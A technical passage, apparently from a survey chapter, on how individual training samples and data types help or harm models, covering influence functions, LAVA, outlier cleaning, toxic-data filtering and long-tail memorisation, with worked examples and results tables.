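$$\text{training loss} + k\,\varepsilon\,W + \text{an error term},$$

where $W$ is the distance between the two data sets, $\varepsilon$ limits how sharply the model's output can change with its input, and $k$ does the same for the loss. The error term is small if similar inputs nearly always have the same label in both data sets. The bound works in only one direction. A small distance guarantees a good result when the other terms are small, but a large distance does not guarantee a bad one.

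LAVA values a sample by computing how fast the distance would change if that sample had slightly more weight and all the others slightly less. A sample counts as harmful if giving it more weight would increase the distance. Calculating the distance also yields these rates, and a standard approximation makes the calculation feasible for large data sets. Just and colleagues report that LAVA was better than earlier valuation methods at finding mislabeled, noisy and irrelevant samples, and orders of magnitude faster.

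LAVA is in effect an outlier score that compares each sample with the target's data instead of the rest of the training data. This answers half of the objection to outlier scores, as we can see by applying the idea to the number of sacks in the fertiliser example. When the test fields get one to four sacks, the distance between the training and test inputs is 1.5 sacks with the ten-sack field and zero without it, so the field counts as harmful. When the test field gets eight sacks, the distance is 4.8 with the ten-sack field and 5.5 without it, so the field counts as helpful. Both classifications are correct if the ten-sack field gave 4 tonnes.

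If the field gave 10 tonnes, LAVA's result for small doses is wrong. The field still increases the distance, and including the labels would not change that, because 10 tonnes is also far from anything the test fields gained. Yet the straight line was more accurate with the field than without it. A nearest-neighbour model would never use that field to predict the gain from one to four sacks, so removing it would have no effect on that learner. LAVA gives the field the same value for both learners. It would also give the same value whether people judged the model by accuracy or by fairness, as long as the validation data were the same.

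## Samples that help one goal and harm another

LAVA gives a sample the same value for accuracy and fairness, but an influence function can give it a different value for each, because any differentiable measure can replace the evaluation loss. Chhabra and colleagues used influence functions to score the same training samples by their effect on accuracy, fairness and robustness.

### Accuracy, fairness and robustness

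For accuracy they used the validation loss. For fairness they used the demographic parity gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people:

$$F(\hat\theta) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid g=1] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid g=0]\,\big|.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of the positive class and $g$ is the group. The influence formula with $\nabla F$ in place of $\nabla L$ estimates how removing a sample changes this gap. If the estimate is positive, removing the sample would widen the gap, so the sample helps fairness.

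For robustness they used the loss on validation inputs that an attacker has altered. With a linear classifier that has coefficients $\theta$ and intercept $b$, the attack replaces each input $x$ with

$$x' = x - \gamma\,\frac{\theta^\top x + b}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

which moves it by the shortest route to the decision boundary and a little beyond.

Chhabra and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data, with 150 training samples and 100 validation samples in two overlapping clusters, one per class. Most of the training samples helped accuracy and most harmed fairness, so at least some did both. People in the positive class were mostly from the majority group and people in the negative class mostly from the minority, so a model that separated the classes well also treated the groups differently. The estimates were reliable on this data. When the researchers retrained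 the model without each of 125 samples in turn, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.99 for all three measures. These results are evidence about single samples, but they come from data where class and group largely coincide.

They then removed at most ten samples for each measure, and each measure improved. Accuracy on the altered inputs rose from 0.01 to 0.42, but the new model would still be vulnerable to a new attack. The old classifier gives $x'$ a score of $(1-\gamma)(\theta^\top x + b)$, which always has the opposite sign from the original score, so the attack reverses every answer. The altered inputs end up close to the old boundary, and retraining shifts the boundary, which puts many of them back on the correct side. An attacker who repeated the calculation with the new coefficients would reverse every answer again.

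The four real data sets were census records, a bank's marketing records, photographs of faces and tweets, each with 18,000 to 62,497 training samples. For each measure, Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training samples as a group, retrained a logistic regression and tested it on new data. Robustness improved on all four data sets, and fairness improved most where the gap in fairness had been large. Removing samples at random improved neither. Accuracy rose by 10% on the bank data but hardly changed on the other three, perhaps because logistic regression was already as accurate as it could be on them.

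Another experiment by Chhabra and colleagues shows what a model can lose when it is made fairer. An attacker first made the model less fair by adding training samples that were close to chosen targets but had the opposite label. The targets were either random people or people similar to many others. The researchers then removed up to 10% of the training samples to make the model fairer. In the table, a gap of zero means the model's average prediction is the same for both groups.

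| Data set | Attacker's targets | Gap before removal | Gap after removal | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit) | random | −0.029 | 0.000 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | random | −0.060 | −0.082 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Drug (drug use) | random | 0.225 | 0.090 | 65.7 | 61.6 |
| German (credit) | popular | 0.268 | 0.005 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | popular | 0.168 | 0.048 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
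| Drug (drug use) | popular | 0.501 | 0.142 | 66.5 | 65.7 |

Accuracy fell in four of the six cases. The largest drop, 4.1 percentage points, was on the drug data with random targets, where the removed samples as a group had made the model more accurate but less fair. On the Compas data, fairness and accuracy did not conflict when the attacker chose popular targets, but with random targets, removing the samples widened the fairness gap instead of narrowing it.

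### A different task to predict

Some models learn several tasks together, so a sample from one task also affects the predictions for the others. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution*, extended influence functions to such models. In one common design, each task $k$ has its own parameters $\theta_k$, and a penalty pulls them towards shared parameters $\gamma$. For a task that predicts a single number with squared error, the objective is

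$$\sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i (y_{ki}-\theta_k)^2 + \lambda(\theta_k-\gamma)^2\Big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of samples in task $k$. A sample moves the parameters of its own task, these move the shared parameters, and the shared parameters move those of every other task.

Suppose the clinic with waits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days shares such a model with two other clinics. One is fast, with an average wait of 2 days, and the other is slow, with an average of 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction for each clinic is halfway between its own average and the average of all three. Removing the ten-day wait lowers the first clinic's average from 4 to 2.5 days, which also lowers the predictions for the other two:

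| | Fast clinic, next wait 2 days | Slow clinic, next wait 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the ten-day wait | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Prediction without it | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Squared error with it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error without it | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| Removal effect | −0.44 | +0.56 |

The ten-day wait harms the fast clinic's predictions and helps the slow clinic's, although it comes from neither.

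Tu and colleagues checked their estimates against the results of retraining, using synthetic data and motion recordings from the phones of 30 volunteers. Telling sitting from other activities was treated as a separate task for each volunteer. The estimated effect of removing one sample correlated almost perfectly with the actual effect, both for the sample's own task and for other tasks.

To clean data, Tu and colleagues add up each sample's influence over all tasks and remove the samples with the worst totals. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, this raised average accuracy from 91.7% to 93.6%. The total can hide a conflict, because a sample that greatly helps one task and slightly harms another still counts as helpful overall. Wrong labels are an easier case, since Tu and colleagues expected them to harm every task. With 20% of the labels wrong, their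 method's lead over the best competing method grew from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points.

For language models, the evidence concerns whole types of training examples. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model on instructions paired with good answers. They had a language model write exercises about 110 neuroscience papers. The eight types of exercise included definitions, critiques of a study's methods and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types, and left out the type used to test the model. Since all the exercises came from the same papers, the types differed mostly in the task the model had to do.

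To separate the effects of the types, Siboni and Rostami fitted a linear model to the test accuracy:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S\to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the target type $T$ after training on the mixture $M$, and $z_S$ is 1 if $M$ contains type $S$ and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient is reported relative to the average for that target, so it gives the effect of replacing an average type with type $S$.

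On Qwen3-32B, definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.27 percentage points, while multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points. Such opposite effects were clear in 3 of the 28 pairs of types on this model and in 4 on Mistral-24B, a model from another company. Siboni and Rostami found no clear opposite effects when they repeated the experiment with abstracts on cancer treatment, but that test set was about a tenth of the size.

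Similarity is the same in both directions, so selecting by similarity with a single cut-off either includes both members of such a pair or excludes both. When Siboni and Rostami chose training types by their similarity to the target, the mixture contained the most harmful type in four of eight cases. Mistral-24B's accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.7 percentage points lower with the similarity-based mixture than with the mixture chosen by measured effects.

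Critiques were the most harmful type for multi-hop questions. Training Qwen3-32B on all seven types other than multi-hop questions raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, but leaving out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. Over the eight cases, however, choosing a mixture for one target lowered the average accuracy on six other types by 2.4 percentage points compared with training on everything.

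Every run had 6,000 examples, so leaving out one type made room for more of the others. The results therefore show the effect of replacing data, and deleting the critiques without replacing them might help less. Scoring was also automatic, and an answer passed if it was similar enough to a reference answer written by a language model. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

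Two data sets can also help each other by very different amounts. In *DATAPROPHET*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of a small image-and-text model on 20,000 examples from each of 14 data sets, and tested every version on all 14. Training on Open-Spatial, which asks where objects are, improved the score on DocVQA, which asks questions about documents, by 15.9%. Training on DocVQA improved the score on Open-Spatial by 26.1%. The gains were hard to predict by intuition. For example, training on questions about text in screenshots improved spatial reasoning by 12.9% but chart reading by only 5.6%.

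Qi and colleagues also found a formula that predicts much of this without training. It multiplies the similarity of the two data sets' questions, answers and images by the variety of the source's questions and by the ratio of the source's difficulty to the target's. They measured difficulty by how badly the untrained model predicts the answers. The ratio makes the score change when the source and target are swapped. The formula's rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.86 with the measured gains, but Qi and colleagues developed it on the same 14 data sets.

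### Recognising toxic text and producing it

Developers often remove insulting or obscene text before they train a language model. In 2023, when this was already common, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested its effects on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored web pages from C4, a large public collection, with a toxicity classifier called the Perspective API, and trained a new model on the pages that each filter kept. They then measured how well the models recognised toxic text, how often they produced it, and how well they answered questions on other subjects. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all the pages:

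| Pages removed | Pages kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

The toxic pages helped a model meant to moderate a forum and harmed one meant to write politely. Having less training data may explain part of the losses, since the strictest filter removed 39% of it. But removing the least toxic pages also reduced the amount of data, and recognition of toxic text still improved.

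A quality filter also had mixed results. It used a classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of pages improved question answering by 2.5% on average and by 6.1% for biomedical questions, but lowered the score for questions about books by 2.2%. Removing the lowest-scoring 54% lowered the score for questions about books by 6.7%, even though text from books gets some of the best quality scores. All these comparisons are between large groups of documents, so they do not measure the effect of any single page.

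Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text their models produced without further training to prevent it. Developers now usually post-train their models, which shapes how the finished model behaves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic data might be useful when post-training follows. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

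The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, in response to prompts from a test set called Toxigen:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
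| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without further treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, and the difference was largest with steering. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it as the model generates text. Removing the 4chan text would raise toxicity from 16.3 to 36.3 if the developer plans to steer the model weakly, but lower it from 49.5 to 41.4 if the developer plans to use the model as it is.

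Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores features. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i} |v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity likewise has a more distinct direction in a model that has seen more of it, steering can suppress it with less damage to other abilities. In line with this, simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the activations of the Olmo model with 25% 4chan text than from those of the clean model.

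Weak steering did little damage to either model's general language ability. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from about 2.6 for both models to 3.23 for the model trained with 4chan text and 2.88 for the clean model. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

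### Scarce and plentiful data

The value of a sample also depends on how many others there are. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied which samples to keep when shrinking a data set. They started with a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies the input by a list of weights and answers according to the sign of the result. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from them. A third perceptron with weights $J$, trained only briefly, gives each sample a margin,

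$$m = y\,(J\cdot x),$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. A large margin means that the sample is far from the decision boundary and easy to classify. A small or negative margin means that it is hard.

The theory predicts that keeping the easy samples works better when the full data set is small relative to the number of weights, and that keeping the hard ones works better when it is large. When data are scarce, keeping the hardest samples is worse than keeping random ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on subsets of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In those experiments, they measured a sample's difficulty by the average size of the errors that several briefly trained networks made on it.

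A simpler learner shows why easy samples are better at first. It estimates the teacher's weights by adding up the inputs, after reversing the sign of those labeled −1. Each sample contributes its margin in the teacher's direction and random noise in every other direction. With about as many samples as weights, easy samples with an average margin of 1.5 give an estimate about 34 degrees from the teacher's direction and an error rate of 19%. Hard samples with an average margin of 0.3 give an estimate about 73 degrees away and an error rate of 41%.

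Once the learner has estimated the rough direction of the boundary, it must still find the exact position. If the boundary is a point on a line, easy samples at 0.1 and 0.9 locate it only to within a range of 0.8, while hard samples at 0.49 and 0.51 narrow that range to 0.02.

Many outliers are hard samples, so a rule that deletes them may help a small data set and hurt a large one. But the perceptron theory assumes that the teacher labels every sample correctly. In real data, many of the hardest samples have wrong labels, and adding more data does not correct them. The experiments also compared groups of samples ranked by difficulty, rather than following individual samples as the data set grew.

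### A different model

The same data can alter one model and leave another unchanged. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a teacher language model, prompted that it is obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers. A student model then trains only on these numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names cats, although the training data never mention them.

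Cloud and colleagues found the effect with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. On that view, the effect depends on the training procedure as well as the base model. An outlier detector would find little to flag in lists of numbers. The effect comes from a whole set of number sequences, and a liking for cats is harmless in itself, so the example shows that data can affect one model and not another, but not that the same data can help one and harm another.

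A rare but normal image can help a classifier and harm an anomaly detector. The detector trains only on normal images and gives a new image a high score if it differs from them, whereas the classifier also trains on abnormal images. Suppose a single number describes each X-ray, and the healthy training images are at 0, 1, 2 and 6, where the one at 6 is unusual. The test images are a healthy one at 3.5, an unusual healthy one at 6.2 and a diseased one at 7.

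The detector scores each image by its distance to the nearest training image. With the unusual training image, the diseased test image scores 1, lower than the healthy image at 3.5, which scores 1.5. Without it, the diseased image scores 5, the highest of the three test images, so the unusual image harms the detector. Suppose a classifier has the same healthy training images plus a diseased one at 7.5, and gives each test image the label of its nearest training image. With the unusual image, it labels all three test images correctly. Without it, the classifier mislabels the healthy image at 6.2 as diseased, so the unusual image helps the classifier.

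Meissen, Getzner and colleagues (2023) found in *How Low Can You Go?* that anomaly detectors often need very few training images. Their method groups the training images by their representations in a neural network and keeps the image closest to the centre of each group. On chest X-rays, a detector trained on 25 images chosen this way gave the diseased image the higher anomaly score in 79.2% of pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, compared with 78.0% for a detector trained on the full set of several thousand. When one of the researchers, who was not a radiologist, picked 25 clear and typical images by eye, the figure rose to 81.0%.

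An outlier detector would remove everything far from the centre, and doing so worked here, but not everywhere. With 25 images, at least one selection method beat training on all the images in 25 of 67 categories, but some of the methods used labeled validation images. The method that used no labels beat full training on average for only two of the seven data sets, the chest X-rays and a set of brain scans.

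Meissen and colleagues also trained a detector on each chest X-ray alone, and the images far from the centre gave worse detectors. This measures each image's effect as the entire training set, not as one image among thousands. Their claim that such images help classifiers relies on earlier research, which found that classifiers can memorise rare samples and contrast them with other classes. They did not train a classifier on the same images in their own experiments.

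Leaving out the rare images also makes the detector more likely to flag similar patients. Meissen and colleagues consider this desirable, because an X-ray with an implant or a deformity deserves a closer look. A hospital that wants alarms only for disease would count these alarms as errors.

Different models can benefit from the same data. Siboni and Rostami measured the effects of their exercise types on each of five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Mistral-24B. The effects on the largest Qwen3 model correlated at 0.88 with those on Mistral-24B and at 0.76 to 0.92 with those on the smaller Qwen3 models. Of the 21 effects on the three reasoning tasks, 11 had the same sign in all six models. Critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by more than 9 percentage points in every model.

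## What happens to a model when outliers are removed

When an outlier score and an influence estimate disagree about which samples to remove, we can test them by removing each method's choices and retraining the model. Hara and colleagues did this with two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

### Outliers and influential images

They set aside 10,000 images from each collection for validation, which left 50,000 digits and 40,000 photographs for training a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images. They ranked the training images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, by Isolation Forest, by Koh and Liang's influence function, by SGD-influence, and at random. For each ranking, they removed the top-ranked images, retrained the network and measured its error on 10,000 test images. They repeated the experiment with 30 random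 splits between training and validation data.

Removing outliers brought no statistically significant improvement on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whichever detector was used, and neither did removing images at random. Removing the images with the most harmful SGD-influence lowered the error significantly for 10 to 1,000 removals on MNIST and for 10 to 100 on CIFAR-10. With 100 removals, the error fell in 25 of the 30 splits on MNIST and in 26 on CIFAR-10. Choosing images with Koh and Liang's formula also lowered the error significantly, but by less.

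The comparison was fair to the detectors. Hara and colleagues fitted both to the validation images, which they treated as examples of healthy data, and then scored the training images by how much they differed from those. Isolation Forest used the trained network's internal representations of the images, which contain some information about the task. But neither detector used the validation labels or the validation loss.

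The autoencoder tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which also look like outliers to a person. The influence method picked less striking images, with confusing shapes or backgrounds. An autoencoder has trouble rebuilding a vivid background even when the object in front of it is easy to recognise. It can easily rebuild a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, but training on that digit can shift the boundary between the two classes.

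The experiment has some limits. In the main comparison, the network trained on all the images for the first 19 of its 20 passes through the data and skipped the removed ones only in the last. Hara and colleagues also ran a version that skipped them from the start. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were carefully prepared, so they contain few broken images for a detector to find. There may also be a gain too small to be significant over 30 splits.

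### Unusual values in tables

Tables from real organisations contain more errors than benchmark images. *CleanML* tested outlier cleaning on four of them: brain recordings (EEG), sensor readings, credit records and Airbnb listings. It looked for outliers with the three-standard-deviations rule, the boxplot rule and Isolation Forest. It replaced each unusual value, for example with the mean or median of its column, and kept the rest of the row. With seven kinds of classifier and several ways of replacing values, this gave 560 combinations, and it tested each on 20 random splits of the data.

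Cleaning improved the results in 176 combinations, made no significant difference in 339 and worsened them in 45. Only half of the combinations compare training on cleaned data with training on the original data. The other half use a model already trained on cleaned data and compare its results with and without cleaning the new inputs. The two halves gave similar results.

The average hides large differences between the tables:

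| Data set | Improved | No significant difference | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 80 | 57 | 3 |
| Sensor | 62 | 62 | 16 |
| Credit | 20 | 98 | 22 |
| Airbnb | 14 | 122 | 4 |

Four fifths of the improvements came from the two tables of instrument readings, possibly because extreme instrument readings are often errors, while an extreme value in a credit record may describe a real customer. The CleanML team could not check this explanation because they did not know which flagged values were errors.

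The effect of cleaning also depended on the model. Cleaning helped nearest-neighbour classifiers in 42 of 80 combinations and worsened them in 4. A single extreme value can distort the distances that these classifiers use. Cleaning helped AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, in only 10 combinations and worsened it in 14. When the team used validation results to choose both the classifier and the cleaning method for each comparison, cleaning improved one result out of eight and made no significant difference to the other seven. A search over models can pick one that outliers barely affect, which leaves less for cleaning to improve.

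A larger study used data about people and found more harm. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluated 26,400 models on five tables of census, credit and health records. They measured accuracy and also equal opportunity. Equal opportunity compares recall between two groups, such as men and women. Recall is the share of the people who should get a positive answer, such as a loan, who do get one from the model. Fairness worsens when the gap in recall grows. The table counts the configurations in which automated cleaning made a significant difference:

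| Cleaned errors | Configurations | Accuracy better | Accuracy worse | Fairness better | Fairness worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 189 | 42 | 90 | 7 | 92 |
| Missing values | 108 | 47 | 14 | 16 | 40 |
| Suspected label errors | 21 | 13 | 5 | 17 | 1 |

Outlier cleaning was the only kind of cleaning that lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. It never improved both accuracy and equal opportunity in the same configuration. The effect of cleaning on fairness depends on how fairness is defined. Predictive parity compares precision across groups, where precision is the share of a group's positive predictions that are correct. Outlier cleaning worsened predictive parity in 45 configurations and improved it in 28. Correcting suspected label errors nearly always improved equal opportunity, but it worsened predictive parity in 10 of the 21 configurations and improved it in 7.

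The boxplot rule harmed fairness most often, in 50% of cases, compared with 33% for Isolation Forest and 25% for the three-standard-deviations rule. Guha and colleagues think this is because the boxplot rule wrongly flags many records. It flags any value that lies outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Suppose that 80% of the people in a census have no investment income. The middle half of the column is then all zeros and has a width of zero, so the rule flags everybody who has any investment income. Replacing those values with the median turns them into zeros too, so the column loses all its information even though every entry was correct.

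These numbers do not measure the effect on training alone. Guha and colleagues tested the cleaned model on cleaned inputs and the original model on original inputs, so some of the loss may come from erasing useful values in the test data. Tables with two sensitive attributes, such as sex and race, are also counted twice. CleanML tested its two models on the same cleaned inputs, which may be one reason its results were more favourable. Another is probably the kind of data, since Guha and colleagues used no instrument readings from machines or factories.

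While extending CleanML's software, Guha and colleagues also found a bug that sometimes mixed up the names of the cleaning methods. CleanML had reported improvements in 99 of 168 combinations with the boxplot rule and in only 13 of 168 with the three-standard-deviations rule. The bug makes this comparison between detectors unreliable.

### Looking for outliers with influence scores

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested whether influence scores could find both outliers and wrong labels, which would make a separate outlier detector unnecessary. They contaminated the training data, usually 10% of it, in three image datasets and three tabular datasets, then trained neural networks on the contaminated data and computed influence with TracIn.

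They compared four ways of turning these estimates into one score per sample. One was self-influence. The other three combined a sample's effects on the validation samples: by adding them up, by averaging their sizes without regard to sign, or by adding them up within each class and taking the lowest total. Self-influence was the best at finding random label errors. It did not work nearly as well for other kinds of contamination:

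| Contamination | How well self-influence found it |
|---|---|
| Labels changed at random in all classes | Well, but less well when few labels were wrong |
| Labels changed in one class only | Much less well |
| A class in a table made rare by deleting most of its samples | Only in the table with two classes |
| Images from another collection, such as clothes among digits | Not reliably |
| Images with altered brightness or added stripes | Not reliably |

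None of the other scores reliably found the anomalies either. Adding up the effects worked worst overall, because a sample that helps some validation samples and harms others can have a total near zero.

The networks classified almost none of the samples from the rare classes correctly, but they learned to classify the foreign images perfectly. Myrtakis and colleagues had given each batch of foreign images a single label, chosen at random from the existing classes. Removing one image from such a batch probably changes little, as with duplicates, because the network can still learn the label from the similar images that remain. Each image would therefore have a low self-influence, however strange it looks among the digits.

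In the tables with more than two classes, TracIn's total for the whole training run did not identify the rare samples. In one of these tables, however, self-influence from the first pass alone identified every rare sample. In another, its F1 score started at about 0.6, compared with near zero for the whole run.

Myrtakis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the anomalies, so their experiment does not show whether removing them would have improved the models. An influence score that fails to flag a harmless anomaly can still be a good guide to which samples harm the model. But someone who needs to find foreign or corrupted records for another reason cannot rely on these influence scores.

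### Why a model may need its rare samples

Deleting outliers can also remove the only training samples of a kind that will appear again when the model is used. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proposed an account of learning from data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of sample that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the data. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with handwritten 3s that look like 7s and with film reviews. A negative review normally contains negative phrases, but one of the paper's examples calls a film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". A classifier that relies on the usual phrases would label this review positive.

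A model does better if it memorises the rare reviews in its training data, provided that similar ones turn up later. Memorising here means fitting a sample's label even though the rest of the data suggest another answer. Feldman proved that, when the data have a long enough tail, the lowest error a model can achieve on new data rises with the number of training samples it gets wrong.

Suppose that a fifth of all data comes from 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one sample in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 samples, about 3,700 of these kinds appear exactly once, and together those kinds make up about 7.4% of new data. If a model can recognise a kind only after seeing it, deleting those 3,700 samples can raise its error by as much as 7.4 percentage points.

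Suppose instead that the same fifth of the data comes from a million kinds, each accounting for one sample in five million. About 9,900 kinds appear once in the training set, but together they make up only 0.2% of new data, so deleting their samples does very little harm. An outlier score can show in both cases that the samples are the only ones of their kind in the training set, but it can't show how often their kinds will appear in new data.

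The model must also be able to use the rare samples. Bolatov and colleagues show this with a simple version of the review example, in which each review is described by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative phrases. Positive reviews cluster around a middle value, ordinary negative reviews well below it, and rare negative reviews full of positive phrases well above it.

Suppose that the clusters are at 2, −2 and 6, that each has a standard deviation of 1, and that half of all reviews are positive. A tenth of the negative reviews are of the rare kind. Among the negative reviews, one at 6 has a modified z-score of about 7, twice the usual cut-off. Consider two classifiers:

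- A linear classifier computes the mean of each class and puts the boundary halfway between them.
- A mixture classifier fits a separate bell curve to each of the three clusters and picks the class that is most likely for each value.

With plenty of training data, their error rates on new reviews are as follows:

| Training data | Linear classifier | Mixture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 8.1% | 2.8% |
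| Without the rare negative reviews | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Removing the outliers helps the linear classifier. It cannot recognise the rare reviews even when trained on them, because they lie on the far side of the positive ones. Including them in the training data raises the mean of the negative class from −2 to −1.2 and moves the boundary from 0 to 0.4, so the classifier mistakes more positive reviews for negative ones. The mixture classifier can use the same reviews to learn the third cluster, and its error more than doubles without them. The data, the outlier scores and the evaluation target are the same for both classifiers, so whether the outliers help or harm depends only on the choice of model.

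The long-tail account does not mean that every outlier is valuable. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained networks on typical and atypical samples to see which worked better. They ranked the images in three collections by how much an image had to change before a trained network gave a different answer, with typical images needing larger changes than atypical ones. Unlike an ordinary outlier score, this ranking used trained models, but it largely agreed with people's choices of the worst examples of a class.

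In one experiment, images were ranked from least to most typical, and each network was trained on 5,000 images of about the same rank. On MNIST, the most atypical digits gave the highest accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, images from the middle of the ranking worked better than either extreme. The best slice of CIFAR-10 began 60% of the way up the ranking and gave an accuracy of 77%.

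In a second experiment, they varied the number of images and took them from either the typical or the atypical end of the ranking. For MNIST, atypical digits always gave better results than typical ones. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, typical images were better at first, but atypical ones overtook them at about 10,000 and 20,000 images, respectively. Sorscher and colleagues later found a similar switch from easy to hard samples as the amount of data grew.

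Wrong and misleading labels explain part of the early disadvantage. Carlini and colleagues classed about 10% of the 5,000 most atypical images as memorised exceptions, which include errors and ambiguous images, such as shirts that look like dresses. In a separate test, changing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by about 10%, whichever part of the ranking the images came from. Errors can therefore make a small training set of outliers poor, even if many of its other images are useful.

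The effect of removing outliers also depended on what was measured. Networks trained only on the most typical images did very well on typical test images, and most of their extra mistakes were on atypical ones. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on 5,000 typical images were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input than networks trained mostly on outliers. A developer who cares about robustness might therefore prefer to train on typical images, even when atypical ones give better overall accuracy.

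Another result from the same study is evidence against a simple reading of the long-tail account. Carlini and colleagues trained many networks on MNIST, leaving one training image out each time, and found no statistically significant change in the prediction for any test image. Perhaps few MNIST images are the only example of their kind, or perhaps the differences between training runs hid small effects.

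### Combining rare features

A rare sample can also help a model with cases that don't resemble it overall. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied models that learn rare features separately and then combine them. Their theory is about linear models.

Suppose ordinary houses in a town sell for 200,000. One house with a sauna sells for 215,000, and another with a private pier sells for 240,000. A linear model can learn the base price from the ordinary houses and attribute the extra 15,000 to the sauna and the extra 40,000 to the pier. For a house with both, it predicts 255,000, although no such house was in the training data. If somebody removes the two unusual houses as outliers before training, the model predicts 200,000 for the same house.

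The same process passes on errors. If a clerk recorded the price of the house with the sauna as 251,000, the model would add 51,000 for every sauna. When a feature appears only once, no other samples can correct the error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected squared error grows with the noise in the labels and with the number of these one-time features in the new case.

They also trained neural networks to predict the sum of three handwritten digits. They added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, to the training data. Each character stood for a number from 0 to 9 and appeared only once. Each set of three in the test data contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

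Zhou and colleagues trained each network once without regularisation, so that it memorised the training data, and once with strong weight decay, which prevented this. The table shows the test losses:

| How the network handles the three images | With memorisation | Without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the three results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combines them with a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
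| Separately, then combines them with a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

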